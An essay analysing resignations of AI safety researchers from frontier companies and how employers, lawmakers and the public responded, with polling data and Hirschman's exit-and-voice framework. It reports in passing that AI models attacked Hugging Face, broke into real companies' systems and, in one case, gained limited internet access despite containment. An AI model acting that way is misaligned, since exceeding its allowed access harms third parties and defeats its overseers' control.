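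Some people who leave regain part of their access to what happens inside AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems and had just investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubted that anyone would find the political will to restrain AI while the frontier was "invisible to everyone outside the companies". But an outside assessor mostly sees what a company agrees to show, whereas an employee may come across a problem that nobody meant to reveal.

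Safety work is easiest to hand to a successor when the company already wants it done. Somebody else can write OpenAI's launch reports now that David Robinson has gone, but a research programme that depends on one person's judgement is harder to hand over. After Jan Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved his team, the company put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment. Schulman had more standing than most successors would, but he left for Anthropic less than three months later.

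Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, so the field as a whole lost less than OpenAI did. When a company hires a safety researcher from a university or non-profit group, the field gains less than the company does, because the previous employer loses that researcher.

Influence over decisions is hard to pass on to a successor. A new head of safety gets the title and a place in the meetings, but managers don't yet know how seriously to take the newcomer's warnings. The person who left may have spent years earning that trust. This influence is easy to overestimate, though, as Daniel Kokotajlo found when Sam Altman agreed with him about safety and little changed.

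Colleagues also learn from one another what they can safely say. When a respected researcher asks awkward questions before every launch, a junior one finds it easier to do the same. If the respected researcher resigns, the successor starts without that reputation and may have seen how the predecessor's quarrel with management ended.

Suppose a researcher would otherwise have stayed for three more years, and the company needs six months to find a successor who does 80% as much useful testing. The company loses half a year of testing during the search and a fifth of the remaining two and a half years, for a total of one year, or a third of what the researcher would have done. If the successor has only 30% of the researcher's influence over decisions, the loss is two and a quarter years of influence out of three. These invented figures show how a tester and a research director at the same company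 can give up very different amounts by leaving.

Employees sometimes use the replacement effect to excuse work they think is harmful, arguing that somebody else would do it. The same reasoning applies to the good they do. Anyone who says both "it would happen without me" and "I make a difference here" must believe that the company can easily replace the people who make its models more capable but not the people who make it careful. That could well be true of a company that hires mainly for speed. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, and Anthropic could probably find someone equally good at it who worried less.

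Benton found a version of this belief common among safety researchers he knew. They felt their companies were trapped in a race where stopping would let "less conscientious people take their place" and continuing might mean taking part in enormous harm. This is the replacement effect applied to whole companies. The argument is stronger at that scale because a rival can take over a company's customers and hire its staff, but it gives every company in the race the same reason to continue.

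### Influence that ends before the job does

People who resign can lose only the influence they still have, which may be much less than their job title implies. Leike, for example, complained that his team was short of computing power. A few days after he left, Fortune reported that the superalignment team had never come near the fifth of computing power that OpenAI had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

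The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It referred to the computing power of mid-2023, and it did not specify whether the team would get a fifth of that amount every year or a fifth once, spread over four years. The table below illustrates this, assuming a company starts with 100 units of computing a year and triples that figure annually.

| Year | Company's computing | Team's share if it gets 20 units every year | Team's share if it gets 20 units over four years |
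|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A growing company could keep such a promise exactly while safety research shrank to a tiny part of its work. By May 2024, Leike had little influence over computing resources, so he gave up little of it by resigning. Ilya Sutskever was in a similar position, because he had lost his seat on OpenAI's board when Altman returned in November 2023, six months before Sutskever resigned. Both men still had their colleagues' respect, and Leike used it when he urged them to change the company as he left.

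Cases like this call for caution, because somebody who has just lost an argument may underrate the influence they had, and influence can return, especially after an accident. In late summer 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real companies' systems, Nolan reported that both developers had taken steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because of growing concern among staff. A safety researcher who had quit in frustration that spring would have missed the weeks when managers had most reason to listen. But the opportunity may have been brief, since OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

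### Ten careful people at a careless company

*Ten people on the inside*, a post published online in January 2025, describes a hypothetical AI company that is in a hurry, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees are seriously concerned about catastrophe, but their managers don't share the concern. Researchers and others argued in the replies about how much the ten could achieve.

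Part of the argument was about computing power. If the company had about a thousand researchers, ten of them would make up 1% of the staff and might expect 1% of the computing. One side raised the estimate to 3%, because many of the ten's requests would also make sense for other reasons, such as checking how employees use the company's own models. The other side lowered it to about 0.3%, because the team would not normally need much computing and managers would value its work less than other research. Someone remarked that 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised the superalignment team, which becomes true in the third year of the illustration above.

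The tenfold gap between 3% and 0.3% mattered less than it seems to, because the person who gave the lower figure thought it was enough for useful research. The deeper disagreement was over whether the ten could change how the company used its models. Those who thought they could pictured safeguards that would not burden other employees. A sceptic with experience of large software systems replied that there are almost no such safeguards. Once engineers finally get something working, they move on, and anyone who wants to change it must show that the benefit is worth the risk of breaking it. The sceptic allowed a partial exception for monitoring done afterwards from records of what the models did, since nobody has to wait for it.

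Both sides agreed that it would matter who the ten were. People with drive and political skill might accomplish a good deal, while ten safety researchers picked at random might manage very little. So if the one person who knew how to get things done left, the group could lose far more than a tenth of its influence.

Another participant in the discussion thought one more careful person mattered less at Anthropic, where many employees would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway. That suggests a researcher who resigns from Anthropic gives up less influence inside the company than one who resigns from a careless company. But careless managers are the least likely to act on what a careful employee tells them, so such an employee may be least useful at careless companies, even though those companies need one most.

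All of these estimates are guesses about an imaginary company. The nearest real case is the superalignment team, and it supports the sceptics. The company had publicly promised the team computing power, and one of its co-founders helped lead the team, but the team still had trouble getting it.

### Who stays behind

Hirschman feared that an organisation's most concerned members would leave first and take their complaints with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a similar process in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He argued that cults often become more fanatical after a shock such as a failed prophecy because the doubters leave, and those who stay no longer hear their objections. The title compares this to a hot liquid, which cools as its fastest molecules escape as vapour. His example was the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had expected Armageddon in 1975. The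 usual explanation for such cases is that people who have given up a great deal for a belief cling to it harder.

At an AI company, the worried employees would be the ones who leave. The average employee would then be less cautious, even though nobody had changed their mind. Conversation could make the remaining employees less cautious still. People who already lean one way often lean further after talking to one another, an effect that Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, call group polarization. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated would become surer of that if none of their colleagues disagreed. The same effect would increase alarm at a company where most people are already worried.

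Simple arithmetic shows how strong the drain would have to be. Suppose 20% of a company's staff are seriously worried about catastrophe, and in a year 20% of them leave but only 10% of the others do. The table gives the worried share after one year and its eventual level if these rates continued.

| Company | After one year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same size, and 20% of new staff are worried | 18% | 11% |
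| Doubles every year, and 20% of new staff are worried | 19% | 19% |
| Doubles every year, and 10% of new staff are worried | 14% | 9% |

At a company that isn't growing, the loss of worried staff would eventually cut their share of the workforce almost in half. At a company that doubles every year, departures hardly affect that share. It depends mainly on whom the company hires, because most of the staff are always new. The frontier companies have grown very fast, so if their staff have become less cautious, hiring is a more likely cause than resignations.

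No published survey seems to have measured how worried a frontier company's staff were before and after a wave of departures, so the evidence is indirect. Kokotajlo's estimate that in 2024 OpenAI lost nearly half the people working on the dangers of AGI fits Hirschman's prediction. So does Coxon's view that people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than many at OpenAI did. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, as had Leike and Schulman. Worried staff may therefore have become scarcer at OpenAI and more concentrated at Anthropic.

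Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, and not only from OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he discusses whether people focused on safety should work at companies like Anthropic at all. Arrivals like his make it hard to tell how departures alone have affected either company.

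Evidence from 2026 counts against a severe drain of worried staff across the industry. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September that more senior employees were in general more concerned. If the most worried people had been leaving first for years, one might expect the reverse. But Marks's remark is one man's impression of his colleagues, and the pattern may instead reflect the field's growth, since many senior staff entered when few people except the worried cared about it.

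By July, 1,386 frontier company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development (Revkin, 2026, *Are We Cooked?*). Some time earlier, a participant in an online discussion about whether staff would speak out had said it would be shocking if even fifty did, out of thousands. The letter was moderate, and signing it carried little risk, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. It shows that many concerned people were still inside the companies, but not whether their share of the workforce had risen or fallen.

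### When exit sets off voice

Hirschman described how departures from East Germany in 1989 made the people who stayed more outspoken. For most of its history, the country had seemed to confirm his original fear that departures weaken protest. Millions of its citizens went west before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the government later let West Germany buy the freedom of many political prisoners. Opposition stayed weaker than in Poland, where discontented people had no equivalent of West Germany to go to.

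In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary or through the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. At the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig, some people shouted that they wanted to get out, and others began to answer, "We're staying here." On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

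In his 1993 essay on East Germany, Hirschman explained that leaving is usually a private act, but that the East Germans who left in 1989 did so together and in full view. Citizens who had never thought of protesting learned how bad things had become, and many loyal ones took to the streets because they were alarmed at losing their neighbours. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim later compared emigration and protest in different parts of the country and found that departures encouraged protest up to a point, but weakened it once too many people had gone.

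Unlike East Germany, an AI company can replace the people it loses, and its researchers leave one or two at a time. But Coxon's resignation did lead some of his former colleagues to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied less than an hour and a half after Coxon posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

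Hubinger was answering only the post in Coxon's thread about what insiders believe. He did not repeat the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and his phrase "trying its best" fits poorly with that charge. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve their successors. His estimate was not unusual. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

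Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems, wrote that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and said that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He wrote that they carried on because of commercial incentives and the belief that they were racing less responsible developers. He said researchers had methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that could reliably align them. The plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

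Marks also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", which he said was the purpose of the July letter. In the same post as his warning, he made an argument for staying, saying he did safety research at Anthropic because he hoped to make the worst outcomes less likely.

Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Lichtenberg's report of this counted him among Anthropic's safety researchers. But Benton had left before Coxon resigned, so only Hubinger and Marks were risking their jobs. In his essay of 11 September, Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. He vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since well before language models made money. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an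 incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from the three days after Coxon's resignation, several by people who still worked at AI companies. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". All of these people used their own names, whereas the then-current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 right to warn letter did so anonymously.

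Coxon's exit was not the only cause of the difference. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism in the meantime, and the summer's break-ins had shaken people at both companies. The July letter came before he left, so his colleagues were already openly worried, just as discontent in East Germany was much older than the departures. His resignation gave them an occasion to say more bluntly what many had signed in careful language, and he had taken the largest risk before any of them spoke.

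Hubinger sounded much like the loyal protesters in Leipzig, who criticised the state because they meant to stay in it. It is less clear whom he could influence. He and Marks addressed the public and asked nothing specific of Anthropic's managers, and Anthropic's leaders had long said that AI might be catastrophic. Employees who confirm what the chief executive already says put little pressure on him. Saying that the company had no plan to solve the problem was more uncomfortable, because it left readers wondering why the company was going ahead.

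### Whether staying changes the employee

Some critics of the companies say that an employee who stays to change one will be changed by it. In an online debate about whether anyone should work at a frontier company, one participant argued that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate their influence on others compared with others' influence on them. The participant suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, but across a whole group, influence given must equal influence received.

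The second point is true only on average. A particular researcher may influence the company more than it influences them, and a newcomer with no authority is in a very different position from the head of a team. A small influence on the company may also matter more than a large influence on the employee. If a researcher becomes a little complacent over five years but persuades managers to delay one dangerous model, staying might be worthwhile.

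If staying made people less concerned about AI, long-serving staff should be less worried than new staff. Marks's remark about senior employees suggests the opposite, although seniority is not the same as length of service, and calmer people may have been less likely to be promoted. Hubinger has worked on the problem for nearly ten years and still thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

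People's willingness to act on the belief might change more easily. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting through the situation alive. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do that when Anthropic's stock-market listing brought in billions. But under Thomas's condition, someone who thinks that resigning would improve the odds by much less than 1% can consistently keep both the shares and the job. Outsiders, and perhaps the employee himself, cannot tell whether that estimate is correct or whether the shares have influenced it.

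Employment affects what people say in public. Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to the company's communications staff before he published it or started work there, though the essay gave only his own views. Hinton kept his criticism to himself until he had left Google. Alex Turner, a research scientist whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026. In September he said publicly that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

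William Saunders and Steven Adler likewise became much more critical after they left OpenAI. The job may have muted them or even softened their views. But people who leave also find new colleagues, who may be campaigners or independent safety researchers and who influence them too. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to record what researchers thought before they joined, while they worked there and after they left. A leaver's harsher opinion of the company is therefore not necessarily the more accurate one.

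## What companies, lawmakers and the public did afterwards

The clearest result of any public resignation so far is that OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises never to criticise it. Most of the other actions that companies, lawmakers and the public took after researchers resigned had other causes that were at least as strong. Executives rarely admit that a critic made them change course, and several lawmakers had drafted their bills before the resignations that seemed to prompt them.

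### Hinton, 2023

Google responded politely to Geoffrey Hinton's resignation. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said the company was "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly". Hinton had praised Google, so Dean had no accusation or demand to answer. Nine days after news of the resignation broke, Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and said it was training a new model called Gemini. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Microsoft in the race that Hinton had described.

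In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But ChatGPT had already reached a mass audience before Hinton left Google, and the pause letter had already brought news coverage of extinction risk in March. Hinton gave officials the backing of a scientist who had helped invent the technology, though it is hard to name a measure they would not have taken without him.

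Polls do not suggest that Hinton's departure made the public more afraid of AI. On 3 April 2023, four weeks before he left, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question to 1,989 adults in November, the figure was 43%. Sampling error alone would not often produce a three-point fall in samples this large, although online panels are less accurate than the textbook formula implies. The April figure may also have been unusually high because the pause letter was still in the news.

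According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Pew asks once a year, so its results can't show how much of the jump came from Hinton's resignation, the pause letter or people's first experiences with ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

### OpenAI's staff, 2024

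Altman replied to Jan Leike on the day of his thread, writing that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. A day later, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in a longer statement that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI, and promised rigorous testing and strong security. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

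OpenAI had by then dissolved the superalignment team, ten months after announcing it. The company told Bloomberg that it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups to help reach its safety goals. Working alongside the people who build a model may give safety researchers more influence over it than they would have on a separate team. But once the team was gone, outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise about computing power.

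On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's thread, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards within ninety days. Altman was a member, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. OpenAI also announced that it had begun training its next major model, which gave the board a second reason to act. On 16 September, the day before a former OpenAI researcher testified to a Senate subcommittee, the company announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The committee had the power to delay a model's release.

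Five senators led by Brian Schatz had written to Altman in July with questions that closely followed the leavers' complaints. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, whether it would enforce its non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would let the government test its next model before release. Altman answered publicly at the start of August that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing to safety efforts "across the entire company". The 2023 pledge was for research on controlling systems much smarter than people, whereas the new one could cover any safety work, including filtering ChatGPT's everyday answers.

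Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman that summer, asking for evidence that OpenAI no longer discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The following May he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Few other bills can be traced so directly to people who left an AI company.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the most expensive AI models guard against catastrophic harm. After OpenAI opposed the bill in August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote publicly that they had resigned from the company because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely and honestly. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which included protections for whistleblowers, became law a year later.

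The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024 did not lead to a federal law either. Saunders testified with Helen Toner, one of the directors who had briefly removed Altman, and with a former Google employee and a former Meta employee. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had published a plan for licensing AI companies a year earlier, so the witnesses strengthened a case the senators were already making.

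Hawley was still listening to former OpenAI staff two years later, when he chaired a hearing on 30 September 2026 at which Kokotajlo testified. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the published version of his opening remarks, begins with his resignation and the reasons for it. He put the chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. His inside knowledge of OpenAI's models is long out of date, but his resignation still gets him invited to testify.

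The public hardly reacted to the 2024 departures. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 American adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024, which asked nearly the same question as YouGov had in 2023. It found that 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, seven points lower than a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found a similar fall in the share who thought AI did more harm than good, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Lichtenberg thought coverage of Altman's removal and return had made the dispute look to many people like an internal company matter.

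### What the companies did in 2026

When Mrinank Sharma left in February 2026, Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. The same month, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry. Nothing connects this decision to Sharma, but his warning did not prevent it.

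Jacob Coxon's resignation in September came closer to getting a response from company leaders. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Coxon had recommended such agreements in his thread four days before the essay.

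Amodei was already moving in that direction, though. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had signed the July letter from frontier company staff, and that on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged the industry to slow down. Coxon may have hurried Amodei, or made it easier for his rivals to agree with him. An executive also gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown until a company slows down.

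On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Christiano had once led alignment research at the company, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, because recruiting a director takes longer than a day. Still, OpenAI's board gained a member who shared much of Coxon's fear the same week that Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

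OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Because Coxon had spoken earlier that month, the pause could also look like a response, but in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company had already halted training for two weeks in August, before Coxon spoke, and resumed under tighter controls.

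David Robinson published his essay on 3 October, two days after the pause ended. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports. In November the company said it would require safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and would review each model before it moved from research to staff use and again before release. This resembles what Robinson had asked for, since the nuclear industry has long used safety cases. But OpenAI had its own strong reason to adopt them after two containment failures in three months, and Robinson may have been describing a change that colleagues were already planning.

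### Washington and London after Coxon

Politicians reacted to Coxon within hours. Lichtenberg called the response immediate and bipartisan, unlike the response to earlier warnings. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who in 2025 had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

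*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, while Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had already written that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. Lieu's Republican partner on the bill, Nathaniel Moran, asked for careful policymaking and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". A week after the resignation, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules.

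Bernie Sanders went furthest, responding to the news by announcing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until Congress created a federal regulator. The bill proposed prison terms of up to twenty years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. According to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), the speakers were to include Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

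The people who set the House's schedule showed less urgency. The House had only four days of business left before the November elections, Solender noted, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The consumer group Public Citizen complained in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that members of Congress kept expressing concern about AI without passing any safeguards.

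The Trump administration responded coolly to the alarm. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their own risks. Bessent also said the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal addressed a gap in Coxon's plan, since Coxon had doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, but Bessent was responding to the general alarm and also had the summer's break-ins to consider.

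On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified to New York's city council. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher's warning that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". The council has little power over how anyone trains a frontier model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also faced questions there. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies could not say how large the worst-case risk was, which supported one of the former employees' main points.

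By 4 December, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
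- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

Of these sponsors, Trahan responded to Coxon most directly, saying it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines and do its job", but she had introduced her bill before he resigned. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is closer to the summer's break-ins than to anything in his thread, since an AI agent had by then attacked another company's systems. The act's limits on capability growth resemble the pacing agreements Coxon wanted, but the July letter and Pachocki had asked for something similar first. Only the Sanders and Casar bill is both explicitly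 connected to the resignation and as drastic as the temporary ban Coxon had raised, but Sanders had been preparing legislation before Coxon spoke.

### Why Coxon reached more people

Lichtenberg reported 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, which had about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Axios later reported more than 110 million, about eighteen times Leike's total. X counts a view each time it shows a post on a screen, so one person can add several views without reading or believing the post. Lichtenberg's reference to more than 100 million accounts is therefore an overstatement. The figures also cover different lengths of time, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

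Lichtenberg described Leike's message as nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike, Sharma and Coxon all feared that AI companies were letting other aims crowd out safety, but their wording was very different. Leike did not write that AI might kill everyone, and Sharma accused nobody in particular. Coxon named two companies and gave a date by which their own staff feared AI might kill everyone, in terms that someone new to the subject could understand in one reading.

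According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger agreed with it. No senior colleague had publicly confirmed Leike's or Sharma's warnings while still working at the same company. Financial reporters had their own reasons to cover Coxon, because he had just given up his shares and Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

The public had also become more hostile to the industry, and so readier to believe that it was reckless. Lichtenberg argued that when Hinton left, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and a warning had to succeed on its own merits. Several polling groups found that opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, turned negative in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building them quickly was not a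 good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. In polls by Gallup and by YouGov for The Economist, at least 71% opposed a data centre nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg pointed out that a cascade of attention can begin for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Coxon had no control over the announcement, but it gave people a striking reason to believe him about how fast AI was improving.

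### Polls before and after 8 September

To learn whether Coxon changed people's minds, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after he resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, came fairly close. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from Quinnipiac's March poll, even though Americans had learned of the break-ins, the July letter and Coxon's resignation in the meantime. But somebody who had become much more afraid of extinction might still give the same answer about daily life.

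Pollsters asked about extinction from AI in ways that are hard to compare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports one that the magazine The Argument ran in early summer 2026. Landymore reported a Politico poll taken in September.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
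|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026, registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | What is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

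The two September figures are the highest, but someone can see a moderate chance of something, or be somewhat concerned about it, without thinking it likely. The two earlier polls both asked what was likely but differ by 26 points, which shows how much wording and choice of sample can matter. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and reached a similar view of wording, but found that more Americans felt negative about AI than positive in all five.

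Other reports do suggest that public concern about AI rose in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared two weeks after Coxon's thread. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar trend in Britain after the same week of warnings.

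Part of that rise had started long before. YouGov found in June 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race had been growing since March, and the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose back from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 before Coxon said anything. Pew's latest survey, from June 2026, found 52% more concerned than excited about AI, and it came before the break-ins.

The change was also concentrated among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If insiders' warnings were persuading people on their merits, concern should have risen at least a little among conservatives too. Liberals may trust these witnesses more, or they may have grown suspicious of the AI industry for other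 reasons, such as its closeness to the Trump administration. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

### Whether warnings create demand for regulation

People who fear AI may still not press for new laws. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that there was little strong evidence that years of warnings from eminent people had increased public interest in regulating AI. They looked at internet searches after the best-known events, including the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

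Trippenbach and colleagues offered three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and resist messages that force them to. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

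Searches are a crude measure, since someone can want a law without searching for it. The message test used campaign slogans and arguments, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to an insider who has given up a job. Still, other polls support the main claim. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not list AI.

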